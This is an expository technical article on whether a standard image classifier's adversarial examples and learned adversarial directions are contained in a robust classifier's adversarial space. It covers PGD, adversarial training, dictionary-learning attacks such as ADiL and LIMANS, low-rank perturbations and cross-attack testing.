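# Are the adversarial examples of standard classifiers contained in the adversarial spaces of robust ones?

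## The claim, the basic concepts and three meanings of "contained"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. Images are the best-studied case. A change too small for a person to notice can switch a neural network's answer from a correct "dog" to a confident "truck". The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered images and recomputes the alterations as the network changes. This makes the network much harder to fool, though far from immune. A standard model (a "vanilla model" in many papers) is a classifier trained only on clean images. A robust model is trained to resist small alterations, usually by adversarial training.

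In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) take a trained classifier and learn a set of directions in image space whose combinations fool it across a whole dataset. They report that the adversarial space learned from a standard model is a subset of the one learned from a robust model, and they take this as evidence that the data distribution is the underlying cause of adversarial examples.

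The claim that a standard classifier's adversarial examples are contained in a robust one's adversarial space can mean three things. If it is about individual alterations of individual images, it is false. A robust model withstands more alterations than a standard one, so fewer alterations fool it, and a smaller set cannot contain a larger one. If it is about directions, it could be true, but it is a strong claim. A weaker reading is about which attacks succeed, and this is the one that experiments can test directly.

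### Images, budgets and attacks

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each photograph as 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. With these numbers scaled to run from 0 to 1, the image is a point x in a 3,072-dimensional space. A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, and x + δ is the altered image.

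The perturbation budget ε caps the size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the 3,072 squared changes. With ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, every number may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 would also allow three numbers to change from 0 to 1 while the rest stay the same, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. So evidence of containment under one norm and one ε is not yet evidence of containment under any other.

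Write f(x) for the label that a classifier f gives to x, and y for the true label. The perturbations that fool f on x form the set

A(f, x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, x + δ is a valid image, f(x + δ) ≠ y },

where a valid image has all its numbers between 0 and 1. This follows the convention of *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which compares the answer with the true label. Frecon, Anquetil and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, compare it instead with the answer that the model gave before the alteration. The two conventions agree on any image that the model gets right to begin with.

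Attackers find members of A(f, x) by search, and the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation within the budget. It then computes the gradient of the loss L, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising it a little would raise or lower the loss. In the ℓ∞ version PGD moves every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result exceeds the budget or leaves the valid range, a projection Π pulls it back to the nearest allowed perturbation. Then the cycle repeats:

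δ ← Π( δ + α · sign ∇L(x + δ, y) ).

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how far such a search can be trusted by running it from 100,000 random starting points around single images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The losses it reached clustered tightly, without outliers, although the end points lay far apart. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that there might be isolated perturbations with much higher losses that gradients don't lead to.

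The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which an attack finds a fooling perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. A weak attack misses some fooling perturbations, which makes the success rate too low and the robust accuracy too high.

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's weights, the trainer wants to

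minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }.

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates them using the perturbed images as training data. The best CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tested. That was strong for its time, but the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack, which left plenty of adversarial examples for learning an adversarial space.

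Transfer occurs when a perturbation computed on one model (the source) also succeeds, unchanged, against another (the target). It matters in practice because an attacker may have no access to the target's weights. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reviews the large body of research on it. Transferred perturbations are usually less effective than those computed directly on the target. The CIFAR-10 network with 46% accuracy under direct attack kept more than 64% under transferred perturbations.

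### Learned spaces and restricted attacks

A linear subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members, like a line or a plane through the origin. The span of directions d1, …, dk is the subspace of all combinations v1·d1 + … + vk·dk, for any real numbers v1, …, vk. Its dimension is the largest number of those directions that are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others.

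Frecon and colleagues write every perturbation as Dv, where the columns of the matrix D are the k directions. All images share D, but each has its own coefficients v. *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* (Patracone, Anquetil, Liu, Canu and colleagues, 2024) keeps this form. Liu and Canu's own method also uses it, followed by a non-linear projection. An optimisation algorithm picks the directions so that their combinations fool the model on as many images as possible. The span of these directions is the model's learned adversarial space.

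*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the similar term "adversarial subspace" for a different object, a space around a single image built from mutually orthogonal directions that each lead to a misclassification. A direction that fools a model near one image may have no effect near another, so this local subspace can't replace one learned across a dataset.

A restricted attack on a model searches only inside a given space V. The attacker picks the coefficients v to suit the image at hand, using the model's gradients, and then projects. The projection can carry the result slightly outside V. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 1 and a combination comes out, in two coordinates, as (10, 2). Clipping turns it into (1, 1), which is not a multiple of (10, 2). It is therefore cleaner to work with the set of perturbations that the attacker can actually reach,

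R(V, x) = { Π(δ) : δ in V },

where Π enforces both the budget and the valid range for the image x.

No learned space of this kind contains all the perturbations that fool its own model. Neural networks respond continuously to their inputs, so if δ clearly fools a network, every allowed perturbation close enough to δ fools it as well. These perturbations fill a small 3,072-dimensional region, which a 100-dimensional space cannot contain, just as a sheet of paper cannot contain a ball. Clipping doesn't change this, because it adds no dimensions. Mądry and colleagues raised a related doubt after experiments with PGD. The perturbations it found around one image were nearly perpendicular to one another, and some pointed against the gradient at the original image, which led them to think that a subspace view does not fully capture the variety of attacks. So if "contained" meant that every adversarial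 example of the standard model lies in the robust model's learned space, the answer would be no without any experiment.

### Three definitions

Let s be the standard model and r the robust one, and let V(s) and V(r) be the adversarial spaces learned on each. "Contained" can then mean three things.

- Example containment: A(s, x) ⊆ A(r, x) for every image x. Every perturbation that fools the standard model on an image also fools the robust model on it.
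- Span containment: V(s) ⊆ V(r). Every direction in the standard model's learned space lies in the robust model's learned space.
- Attack containment: for nearly all images x that s classifies correctly and on which A(s, x) is not empty, some perturbation in R(V(r), x) belongs to A(s, x). Wherever anything within the budget fools the standard model, something from the robust model's space nearly always does too.

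"Nearly all" needs a figure, 95% for example, and the figure means more if the experimenter fixes it before looking at the results.

Example containment compares the two models directly, one perturbation at a time, without using the learned spaces. Span containment compares only the spaces, so one could check it without running either classifier on another image. Attack containment compares the adversarial perturbations of one model with the learned space of the other.

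### Example containment fails

Suppose, with invented figures, that the standard model classifies 95% of clean images correctly, but some perturbation within the budget fools it on each of these. Suppose also that the robust model withstands every allowed perturbation on 70% of images. The standard model is right on all but 5% of clean images, so at least 70% − 5% = 65% of images are ones on which it has adversarial examples and the robust model has none. For each of these images, A(s, x) is nonempty and A(r, x) is empty, so A(s, x) is not a subset of A(r, x).

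The argument holds for a wide range of numbers. If s is correct but open to attack on a share a of images, and r withstands every attack on a share b, then at least a + b − 1 of the images are in both groups. When a is 95%, any b above 5% produces counterexamples. For Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, b is 46%, so at least 41% of images violate the inclusion. They measured that 46% using the attacks they tried, so the true share may be lower, but the argument fails only if it is 5% or less, about nine times lower.

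Example containment would also imply that the robust model r fails wherever the standard model fails, so its true robust accuracy could be no higher than the standard model's. Example containment therefore holds only if adversarial training has not improved robust accuracy, in which case r should not be called robust.

One could ask for inclusion only on the images where both models have adversarial examples. Counting no longer settles whether inclusion holds, but the requirement is still severe. On each such image, every perturbation that fools the standard model would also have to fool the robust one, including the very small ones that the robust model was trained to resist. The robust model's set of fooling perturbations would therefore have to be at least as large as the standard model's. The available evidence on the size of these sets suggests a looser relation. *How many perturbations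 break this model?* (2022) measures how sparse the set of fooling perturbations around an image is, and finds that this varies a great deal from image to image, especially for adversarially trained networks. Images with a sparse set on the standard network tend to be those that the robust network classifies correctly. A threshold on sparsity identified these images with 67% precision when it was set so that the two kinds of error were equally frequent. This correlation is between the size of a set on one network and correct classification by the other, so it does not show whether any particular perturbation fools both.

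An older convention reverses the inclusion, placing the robust classifier's set inside the standard one's. Nguyen, Wang and Sinha (2017), in *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning*, take the region of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, add all inputs within ε of it, and call the result the adversarial exploitable space. They define robustness as the probability that an input falls outside this space. If one classifier's error region lies inside another's, its exploitable space also lies inside the other's, so the first classifier is at least as robust.

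The two statements are compatible because they are about different objects. Nguyen and colleagues compare sets of inputs, and Liu and Canu compare spaces of directions. A model can err on few inputs while the directions that lead to those errors are many and varied. The older inclusion would give the newer claim some support. If every error of r were also an error of s, any perturbation that fools r on an image, including any in V(r), would fool s on it too. That support would apply only to images where r is itself vulnerable, and the errors of real pairs of models do not nest so neatly. A single clean image that r gets wrong and s gets right breaks the inclusion, and adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on clean images than standard ones.

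### Testing span containment

Among the images x that f classifies correctly, let S(f, V) be the share for which at least one perturbation in R(V, x) fools f. This is the success rate of a perfect optimiser, an attacker who always finds a fooling perturbation if R(V, x) contains one.

Now suppose that V(s) ⊆ V(r). Projection treats a vector in the same way whichever space it came from, so R(V(s), x) ⊆ R(V(r), x) for every image. Whatever an attacker can do inside the standard model's space, the same attacker can do inside the robust model's space. For any classifier f, then, S(f, V(s)) ≤ S(f, V(r)). Applied to the two models in question, this gives

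S(s, V(s)) ≤ S(s, V(r)) and S(r, V(s)) ≤ S(r, V(r)).

The inequality for the robust model is unsurprising. The learning algorithm built V(r) to fool r, so one would expect r to do worse there than inside a space built for another model, whether or not one space contains the other. The inequality for the standard model runs against that expectation, because it requires attacks on s to succeed at least as often inside V(r) as inside the space the algorithm fitted to s itself. A pair of spaces that fails the test will probably fail this second inequality.

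An invented set of results shows how to read the four numbers.

| Model under attack | Success inside V(s) | Success inside V(r) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model s | 90% | 94% |
| Robust model r | 20% | 45% |

Neither row falls from left to right, so these figures are compatible with span containment. If the standard model's row had been 90% and 82%, and the optimiser were perfect, the figures would have refuted span containment. Comparisons down a column don't test it, because span containment doesn't imply anything about which of two models is easier to fool.

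Figures that pass the test still don't prove containment. For example, a toy classifier sees two numbers and answers "light" if their sum exceeds 1 and "dark" otherwise. For the image (0.6, 0.6) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, lowering either number by 0.25 flips the answer. A space made up only of changes to the first number therefore does exactly as well as one made up only of changes to the second. Every inequality holds, but the two spaces share only the zero perturbation. One would also see high success rates in both spaces if the model had many separate weaknesses and each learning run had found a few of them.

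Testing more models makes the test stricter, since the inequality must hold for every classifier, including those not used to learn either space. If V(s) is not contained in V(r), a classifier could exist that violates the inequality because it errs only in a tiny region around x + δ, for some small δ that is in V(s) but not in V(r). Ordinary trained networks may not behave this way, however. Passing the test with two models is weak evidence of containment, and twenty would give stronger evidence.

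Real attackers are imperfect optimisers, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on S(f, V), and the search inside V(r) may have stalled. Nguyen and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, the error region could be a single point, which no practical attack would find. A fairer test is to take each successful perturbation from V(s), before projection, find its closest match in V(r) by least squares, and start the search inside V(r) from there. If V(r) contains V(s), the match is exact and the search begins at a success, so any remaining shortfall counts against containment even with an imperfect attack.

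The derivation above also requires that the attack include no penalty that depends on the choice of directions. The method of Frecon and colleagues penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients in v, which favours perturbations built from few directions, and it keeps this penalty when attacking new images. The same perturbation may then incur a small penalty in one set of directions and a large one in another, so an attacker using the larger space could reject a perturbation that incurs little penalty in the smaller one.

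Least squares can also check span containment without an attack, by fitting each direction of V(s) as a combination of the directions of V(r) and measuring the residual. The residual will almost never be exactly zero, because the two spaces come from separate runs of numerical optimisation. A realistic claim would be that V(s) lies inside V(r) to within a stated tolerance, and the inequalities would then also hold only approximately.

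If two spaces have the same number of independent directions, one can contain the other only if they are identical. For example, a plane through the origin contains no other plane through the origin. To see why this holds in general, suppose V(s) and V(r) both have dimension k, and V(s) ⊆ V(r). Any k independent directions in V(s) are also independent directions in V(r). Since V(r) has dimension k, they span all of it, so V(s) = V(r).

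How to read the table therefore depends on the dimensions of the two spaces. If V(r) has more independent directions than V(s), the invented figures are consistent with nesting. If the two have the same number, nesting would make the spaces identical, and every classifier would show the same success rate in both. The robust model's gap between 20% and 45% rules that out, again assuming a perfect optimiser. So at equal dimension, the asymmetry that seems to suggest a subset is evidence against one in the literal sense. Equal column counts don't guarantee equal dimensions, because a matrix with 100 columns spans fewer than 100 dimensions if some columns are redundant.

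### Attack containment

Attack containment requires the least of the three. Example containment concerns every perturbation that fools the standard model, and span containment concerns every direction in V(s). Attack containment requires only one working perturbation per image, on nearly all images, and that perturbation need not resemble anything in V(s).

Span containment implies attack containment only if V(s) fools the standard model on nearly all the images where any perturbation can. V(r) can then fool it on those images too, because it contains V(s). Attack containment does not imply span containment. In the toy example, changes to the second number fool the classifier but include no change to the first. Example containment does not strictly imply attack containment, because it does not specify which perturbations V(r) contains. This matters little, since example containment is false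 for any pair of models worth comparing.

Experimenters can test attack containment directly with a cross-attack, which attacks one model using only perturbations in the space learned on another. Here they attack s inside V(r) and also run an unrestricted attack on s, such as PGD with many restarts. Attack containment holds at the 95% threshold if the cross-attack succeeds on at least 95% of the images on which the unrestricted attack succeeds. A weak cross-attack understates containment, while a weak unrestricted attack overstates it by leaving out images on which a perturbation it missed would fool s.

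A cross-attack gives the attacker more freedom than a transfer test. A transfer test applies the perturbation computed on r to s unchanged. In a cross-attack, only the directions come from r, and the attacker recomputes the coefficients against s with full use of its gradients. If a perturbation from V(r) transfers to s, a perfect cross-attack also succeeds on that image, but a cross-attack can succeed where no perturbation computed on r transfers.

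The wording of Liu and Canu's abstract fits this weak sense of "contained" fairly well. They also describe the space learned on one model as "model-agnostic", which is consistent with the subset claim if it means that the space can also be used to attack other models. If it meant that every model yields the same span, the standard and robust models would share one space, and "subset" would be an odd word for that.

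Attack containment can hold in both directions: V(s) can be used to attack r while V(r) can be used to attack s, so the relation isn't one-way like that of a subset. It also becomes easier to satisfy as V(r) grows, whatever V(r) was learned from. On CIFAR-10, a V(r) with all 3,072 independent directions would satisfy it automatically, because it would contain every possible perturbation.

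## Learning an adversarial space from a trained model

The methods that learn an adversarial space combine two older kinds of attack. A per-image attack such as PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal attack computes one perturbation for the whole dataset. It looks for the single δ that

maximises L(x1 + δ, y1) + … + L(xN + δ, yN) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and the attacker can then add this δ to any picture without further computation.

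Per-image attacks work well on the network that supplied the gradients but often fail on others, as Patracone and colleagues note. Universal attacks succeed less often to begin with and don't reliably transfer either. *Universal Adversarial Directions* (Choi and Farnia, 2022) analyses universal attacks as a game between a classifier and an attacker who must pick one perturbation for all images. Under mild assumptions the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that for any pairing of classifier and perturbation, at least one side would gain by switching. Choi and Farnia take this as a sign that universal perturbations transfer less well than they could.

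Perturbations of the form Dv, with k shared directions, are a compromise between universal and per-image attacks. With k = 1, the attack is close to universal, since only the strength and sign of a single pattern vary between images. If k equals the number of images, each image could have its own direction, and the attack would be per-image.

### Adversarial Dictionary Learning

Frecon and colleagues published their method in 2021 as SCADA (Sparse Coding of ADversarial Attacks) and soon renamed it ADiL (Adversarial Dictionary Learning). The terms come from signal processing, where a dictionary is a set of patterns that can be combined to reproduce many signals. Here, the dictionary is D, and an image's code is its coefficients v.

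The algorithm needs a trained classifier, N images, and a target label t for each image, different from the label that the classifier currently gives. It looks for one D and N codes that minimise the sum, over all images, of

λ1‖v‖1 + λ2‖Dv‖2² + H(x + Dv, t),

where no direction in D may be longer than 1 in the ℓ2 norm.

The attack comes from the cross-entropy H, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. H is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.1 when it is 90%, so changing the image to lower H raises the probability of the target label.

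The term λ2‖Dv‖2² penalises the squared length of the perturbation but sets no upper limit on it. The optimisation determines how large the perturbations are.

The penalty λ1‖v‖1 favours perturbations built from few directions by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. Without the limit on the length of the directions, it would have no effect, because the algorithm could multiply D by 1,000 and divide every code by 1,000, making the penalty a thousand times smaller without changing any perturbation. With the limit, the penalty also restrains the size of the perturbation, because a combination of directions of length at most 1 cannot be longer than the sum of its absolute coefficients.

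Ordinary dictionary learning alternates between improving the codes with D fixed and improving D with the codes fixed. Each half is then a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. A neural network inside the loss destroys that property, so Frecon and colleagues update D and all the codes together. They use a proximal-gradient step, which follows the gradient of the smooth terms (H and the squared length) and then handles the absolute values and the length limit exactly. Write g(i) for the gradient of the smooth terms with respect to the perturbation of image i, d(m) for the m-th direction, c(i, m) for the coefficient of that direction in image i's code, and γ for the step size. One step is

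d(m) ← Π( d(m) − γ · Σ c(i, m) · g(i) ), with the sum running over all images i,

c(i, m) ← soft( c(i, m) − γ · ⟨d(m), g(i)⟩ ).

Here Π shortens a direction to length 1 if it is longer, and "soft" moves a number towards zero by γλ1, stopping at zero. With γλ1 = 0.1, a coefficient of 0.50 becomes 0.40 and one of −0.06 becomes 0. If the full step does not lower the loss enough, a line search then tries smaller and smaller fractions of the step until one does.

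The first formula shows how a direction comes to be shared. Each image moves d(m) along its own gradient, in proportion to how much that image uses d(m). Updates that help many images add up, while those that help only one tend to cancel. The directions start out random and all the coefficients start at zero, so a direction that no image ever uses is never updated and keeps its random orientation. Such unused directions add to the dimension of the learned space without being adversarial. If V(s) contained a few of them, it would almost certainly fail span containment for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

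Frecon and colleagues prove that the procedure converges towards a stationary point, where no small change to D and the codes lowers the loss to first order. The proof assumes a smooth network. Their test network was not smooth, but they applied the method anyway because they considered the search unlikely to land exactly on a kink. A stationary point need not be the best solution, and a different random start may lead to a different stationary point.

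To attack a new image x, the attacker keeps D fixed, picks a target label and runs the same algorithm, updating only the code v. The last step clips x + Dv to the range [0, 1].

### The first experiments

In their first test, Frecon and colleagues attacked LeNet, a small, old convolutional network that had reached 62.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They learned eight directions from 128 test images and used them to attack another 128. The target label was always the class that the network ranked second. Learning took about half a second per iteration on a laptop, and an attack on new images took 1.5 seconds.

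The experiment attacks only 128 test images, so each image changes the measured success rate by 0.8 percentage points, and a rate of 75% would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. LeNet's accuracy is 62.8%, so it would misclassify about 48 of 128 randomly drawn test images before any attack. Frecon and colleagues count a changed prediction as a success, so some of their successes may be corrections of these errors. They also tuned λ1 and λ2, trying values from 0.001 to 1, on the same 128 images they used to compare the method with other attacks, which favours the method a little.

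The learned directions had visible spatial structure. In one example, the attack changed a frog's classification to "deer" using two of the eight directions, with coefficients 0.63 and −0.78. Together they added red and removed green in the corner where the frog sat. Frecon and colleagues mention preliminary experiments, without figures, in which the patterns depended on the network's architecture as well as on the dataset. This dependence on architecture is in tension with Liu and Canu's view that the data distribution is the underlying cause. In a later summary, Frecon and colleagues report "great transferability" across architectures. Both observations can be true, because patterns that look different may still fool the same network.

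In a June 2021 talk, Frecon and colleagues added results for ResNet-18, a deeper network. Relative size in the table below is the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 length to the image's. DeepFool is a per-image attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: images fooled | CIFAR-10: relative size | ImageNet: images fooled | ImageNet: relative size |
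|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.69% | 0.0091 | 22.66% | 0.00054 |
| DeepFool | 74.22% | 0.0056 | 17.19% | 0.00022 |
| ADiL | 90.63% | 0.071 | 38.28% | 0.0458 |
| Universal | 77.34% | 0.747 | 100% | 1.52 |

The attacks had different perturbation budgets, so the fooling rates alone mean little. ADiL's perturbations were about eight times as large as PGD's on CIFAR-10 and about 85 times as large on ImageNet. The universal perturbation that fooled every ImageNet picture had a larger norm than the pictures. The table supports the claim that shared directions can fool a network on most CIFAR-10 images with perturbations about a tenth the size of the universal one. The result is far weaker on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The fooling rates are all multiples of 1/128, so the test sets were probably no bigger than before.

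### Random batches, greedy growth and projection

A full ADiL step passes every image through the network, which becomes slow with tens of thousands of images. The same talk presented a stochastic version, SADiL, which estimates the gradients from a small random batch. SADiL also goes back to alternating updates, changing D first and then the codes using the new D.

LIMANS, the method of Patracone and colleagues, extends this approach with two stochastic-gradient algorithms, tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is more ambitious than ADiL, which was designed to make attacks that are easy to interpret and need little computation. LIMANS treats the shared directions as a model of the adversarial noise space itself, in which any per-image perturbation is a combination of universal ones. A small set of directions cannot generate every perturbation, so the claim is better read as saying that most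 images have some fooling perturbation of this form. Patracone and colleagues report that this holds with high probability and that the resulting attacks transfer well.

In a companion paper, *A Theoretically Grounded Extension of Universal Attacks from the Attacker's Viewpoint* (2024), Patracone, Viallard and colleagues learn a set of perturbations from which the attacker picks one per image, without combining them. With eight perturbations, the attacker has eight options per image rather than the eight-dimensional continuum that eight directions would give. Having fewer options makes the theory easier, and they derive a bound on how well the learned set will fool the model on unseen images.

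Liu and Canu start from the observation that adversarial directions tend to be perpendicular to decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's answer changes. Because those boundaries depend on a whole dataset, Liu and Canu also study directions across a dataset. They build the space with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice available at each stage and does not go back. For a set of directions, the natural way to do this is to learn one direction, keep it, learn a second that fools the classifier on images where the first could not, and continue.

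Spaces grown this way are nested, so the space of the first eleven directions contains the space of the first ten. Adding a direction therefore never makes a perfect attacker less successful, and one can measure how much each new direction contributes. However, the method cannot undo early choices, and it may never add two directions that are effective only together.

Liu and Canu's non-linear projection can move a combination out of the span, depending on the norm. For an ℓ2 budget, it only shortens the combination, which stays in the span. For an ℓ∞ budget, clipping can move it far outside. Suppose D has two directions, which span a plane in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker scales every combination up until clipping sends each number to +ε or −ε. As the attacker turns once around the plane, each of the 3,072 numbers changes sign twice, so barring coincidences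 there are 6,144 different sign patterns. Neighbouring patterns differ in only one number, and every number changes at some point in the turn, so the patterns together span the whole image space.

The attacker still controls only two coefficients, so the reachable perturbations form a thin surface, but that surface bends through every dimension. After clipping, two planes that share only the zero perturbation could yield many of the same or nearly the same perturbations. Comparing the spans of D would then understate how much the two attacks have in common.

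### Choices that change the learned space

The number of directions matters most, but the fooling rate does not rise steadily with it. In the talk, Frecon and colleagues gave fooling rates on LeNet of 25.78% with two directions, 56.25% with five, 60.15% with ten, 46.09% with fifteen and 57.81% with twenty. The drop from ten to fifteen is 18 images out of 128, more than sampling error would readily explain. Either the fifteen-direction space did not contain the ten-direction one, or the search inside it stalled. Both are plausible, since ADiL does not build nested spaces. The same dip appeared on a LeNet they had trained to resist dictionary attacks (53.90% with ten directions, 44.53% with fifteen).

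The number of directions needed also depends on how many goals the attacker has. *Compositional Targeted Multi Label Universal Perturbations* (2025) considers classifiers that can give a picture several labels at once. An attacker who wants to switch any chosen subset of C labels would need 2^C separate universal perturbations, which is over a million for 20 labels. CIFAR-10 gives each picture only one of ten labels, but there are still 90 pairs of a true class and a wrong one, so eight directions can cover them all only if many pairs share directions.

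The choice of target labels affects which adversarial space is learned. The second most probable class is usually the easiest to reach, so targeting it favours directions between classes that the network confuses, such as cats and dogs. A standard and a robust network may rank the classes differently. If they do, and each network's own second most probable class is used as its target, part of the difference between V(s) and V(r) will come from the labels.

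The mix of images also matters. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable* reports that perturbations cluster by the true label of the image, so clearly that under some assumptions a linear classifier can nearly recover the label from the perturbation alone. A learning set with few trucks would then yield few directions that work on trucks. A set of 128 images covering ten classes has only about 13 images per class.

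Frecon and colleagues found that a smaller penalty weight λ2 raised the fooling rate and made the perturbations larger, as the formula implies. Less predictably, a larger λ1 did the same. With D fixed, a larger λ1 shrinks the coefficients, so the effect probably comes from changes in the directions. Perhaps each direction has to serve many images when each image's code can use only a few directions. If so, sparsity improves the shared part of the space, at least up to a point.

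The penalty λ2 also makes it harder to compare two models. A robust network needs larger perturbations to be fooled, so with the same λ2 its learned attacks may be larger. The two networks' directions would then be fitted at different scales. Enforcing a hard budget by projection avoids this, provided that both runs use the same norm and ε.

Lastly, the stopping rule alone can create an asymmetry. If each run continues until its directions fool, say, 90% of the learning images, the robust network will usually end up with more directions because it is harder to fool. Its larger space then has an advantage in any test of whether it contains the other. Stopping both runs at the same number of directions avoids this, but may leave the robust network's space less complete.

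### Signs of a badly learned space

A space can fit the images it was learned from and still fail on new ones. The eight directions in the LeNet experiment consist of 24,576 numbers fitted to only 128 images, so they could easily overfit. With 128 directions, each image could have its own perturbation, and success on the learning images would be near 100% even if the images had nothing in common. Only success on new images shows that the directions are shared. A large gap between the two success rates means that the space needs more learning images or fewer directions.

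The other warning sign is dependence on the random seed. Two runs on the same model start from different random directions and may end with different ones. Comparing the directions one by one would exaggerate the difference, because two sets can differ in every direction and still span the same space. The comparison should be between spans, or between success rates under a restricted attack.

Interpreting how much of V(s) lies in V(r) requires a baseline from repeated runs on s. Suppose V(s) is learned twice with different seeds, and the second run's space captures only 40% of the squared length of the first run's directions. If V(r) also captures about 40%, the method has detected no effect of adversarial training, even though strict span containment fails. If V(r) captures 70%, something about the robust model makes its directions more inclusive.

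### Whether perturbations are low-rank

A learned space is useful only if a modest number of directions serves many images. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* that adversarial perturbations are inherently low-rank. Their argument and measurements concern a different kind of rank, so they aren't direct evidence that this condition holds.

The theoretical part treats the network as linear near an image x. Let J be the Jacobian, a table with one row for each of the C classes, each row giving the gradient of that class's score with respect to the image. To move from the true class y to the nearest rival class k, the perturbation must close the gap m between their scores. With w for row k of J minus row y, the condition is ⟨w, δ⟩ ≥ m, and the shortest solution is

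δ = (m / ‖w‖²) · w.

This δ is a combination of two rows of J, so it lies in the row space of J, which has at most C dimensions. For CIFAR-10, C is 10, while the whole image has 3,072 dimensions. Each gradient that an iterative attack computes is also a combination of the C rows of J at the current point, but PGD in the ℓ∞ norm then takes the sign of each entry, and the result generally lies outside that space.

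The derivation holds for one image at a time. For a linear classifier, J is the same everywhere, so the nine directions given by differences between its ten rows would work for every CIFAR-10 image. A neural network has a different J at each image, so the rows for 128 images could span up to 1,280 dimensions. A small shared space exists only to the extent that J is similar across images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025) also builds perturbations from a few directions, but it takes them from the Jacobian at the image being attacked, so its success isn't evidence that images share a small space either.

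Liu and colleagues treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixels and computed its singular values, which describe how many simple row-and-column patterns are needed to build the matrix. They did this for 1,000 images under two attacks. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were near zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The changes clustered more tightly around zero for an adversarially trained network. Some of this clustering would occur with any small perturbation, because a perturbation cannot change a singular value by more than the perturbation's length.

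They also rebuilt perturbations from only the top 20% of singular values. The median length of a successful attack rose about 7%, from 2.27 to 2.44, so the discarded part was not essential. But for a 224 × 224 channel, matrices of that rank still have about 36% of the original degrees of freedom. Low rank in this sense also doesn't imply that different perturbations share directions. A perturbation that changes one pixel has rank one, but the set of all such perturbations spans the entire image space.

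In a control experiment in the same study, Liu and colleagues took gradients on 9,000 images from a reference network, DenseNet-121, and extracted about 9,000 principal components, the linear directions along which the gradients vary most. Restricting a black-box attack to those directions barely helped. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and rebuilds it, helped much more when trained on the same gradients. When the attack used the autoencoder together with maps of the pixels that matter most for the classification, the median perturbation it needed on CUB-200 fell from 2.64 to 0.82. On a robust network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, it fell from 2.95 to 0.88.

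So something learned from one network helps attack others, including robust ones, but it may be a curved set that a linear span describes poorly. The experiment does not rule out a linear space, because it measured how efficiently an attacker who sees only the target's labels can search, using 100 images per model. An attacker with gradients might find good perturbations in the same linear directions.

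The relevant matrix for finding a shared space has one column per image, containing that image's whole perturbation. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) builds this matrix for the MNIST test set, using a one-step relative of PGD. On a standard model, most of the perturbations lay in a small subspace spanned by the first few singular vectors, but on adversarially trained models they did not. This may not hold on CIFAR-10, because MNIST digits are far simpler than photographs and a one-step attack samples only some of the perturbations that fool a model. If it does hold, a robust model needs more directions than a standard one before its learned space is equally complete, and a comparison at equal k would be between a nearly complete V(s) and a partial V(r).

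## Attacking each model inside the other's space

Frecon and colleagues reused their LeNet directions on new images, which is half of a cross-attack. The other half is using the directions on a different network. A standard model s, a robust model r and a space learned on each give four pairings of model and space, and the attack success rates for these pairings form a two-by-two table.

### Setting up the four attacks

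In each pairing, the attacker keeps the matrix of directions D fixed and looks for the coefficients v that

maximise L( x + Π(Dv), y ),

where L is the loss of the model under attack. For an ℓ∞ budget, the slope of this loss in the m-th coefficient is ⟨d(m), g⟩. Here d(m) is the m-th direction and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, with a zero wherever Π has clipped a number.

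A plain gradient search on v can give different success rates for two matrices with the same span. One step of size a moves the combination by a·DDᵀg, which favours long directions and groups of similar ones. Replacing D with an orthonormal basis Q, made of perpendicular directions of length 1 with the same span, avoids this. The step becomes a·QQᵀg, where QQᵀg is the projection of g onto the space and is the same for every choice of Q.

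Another problem is that a number clipped to +ε or −ε contributes nothing to the slope. An attacker who starts with large coefficients therefore gets little guidance, and none if every number is clipped. Small starting coefficients and several restarts reduce this risk.

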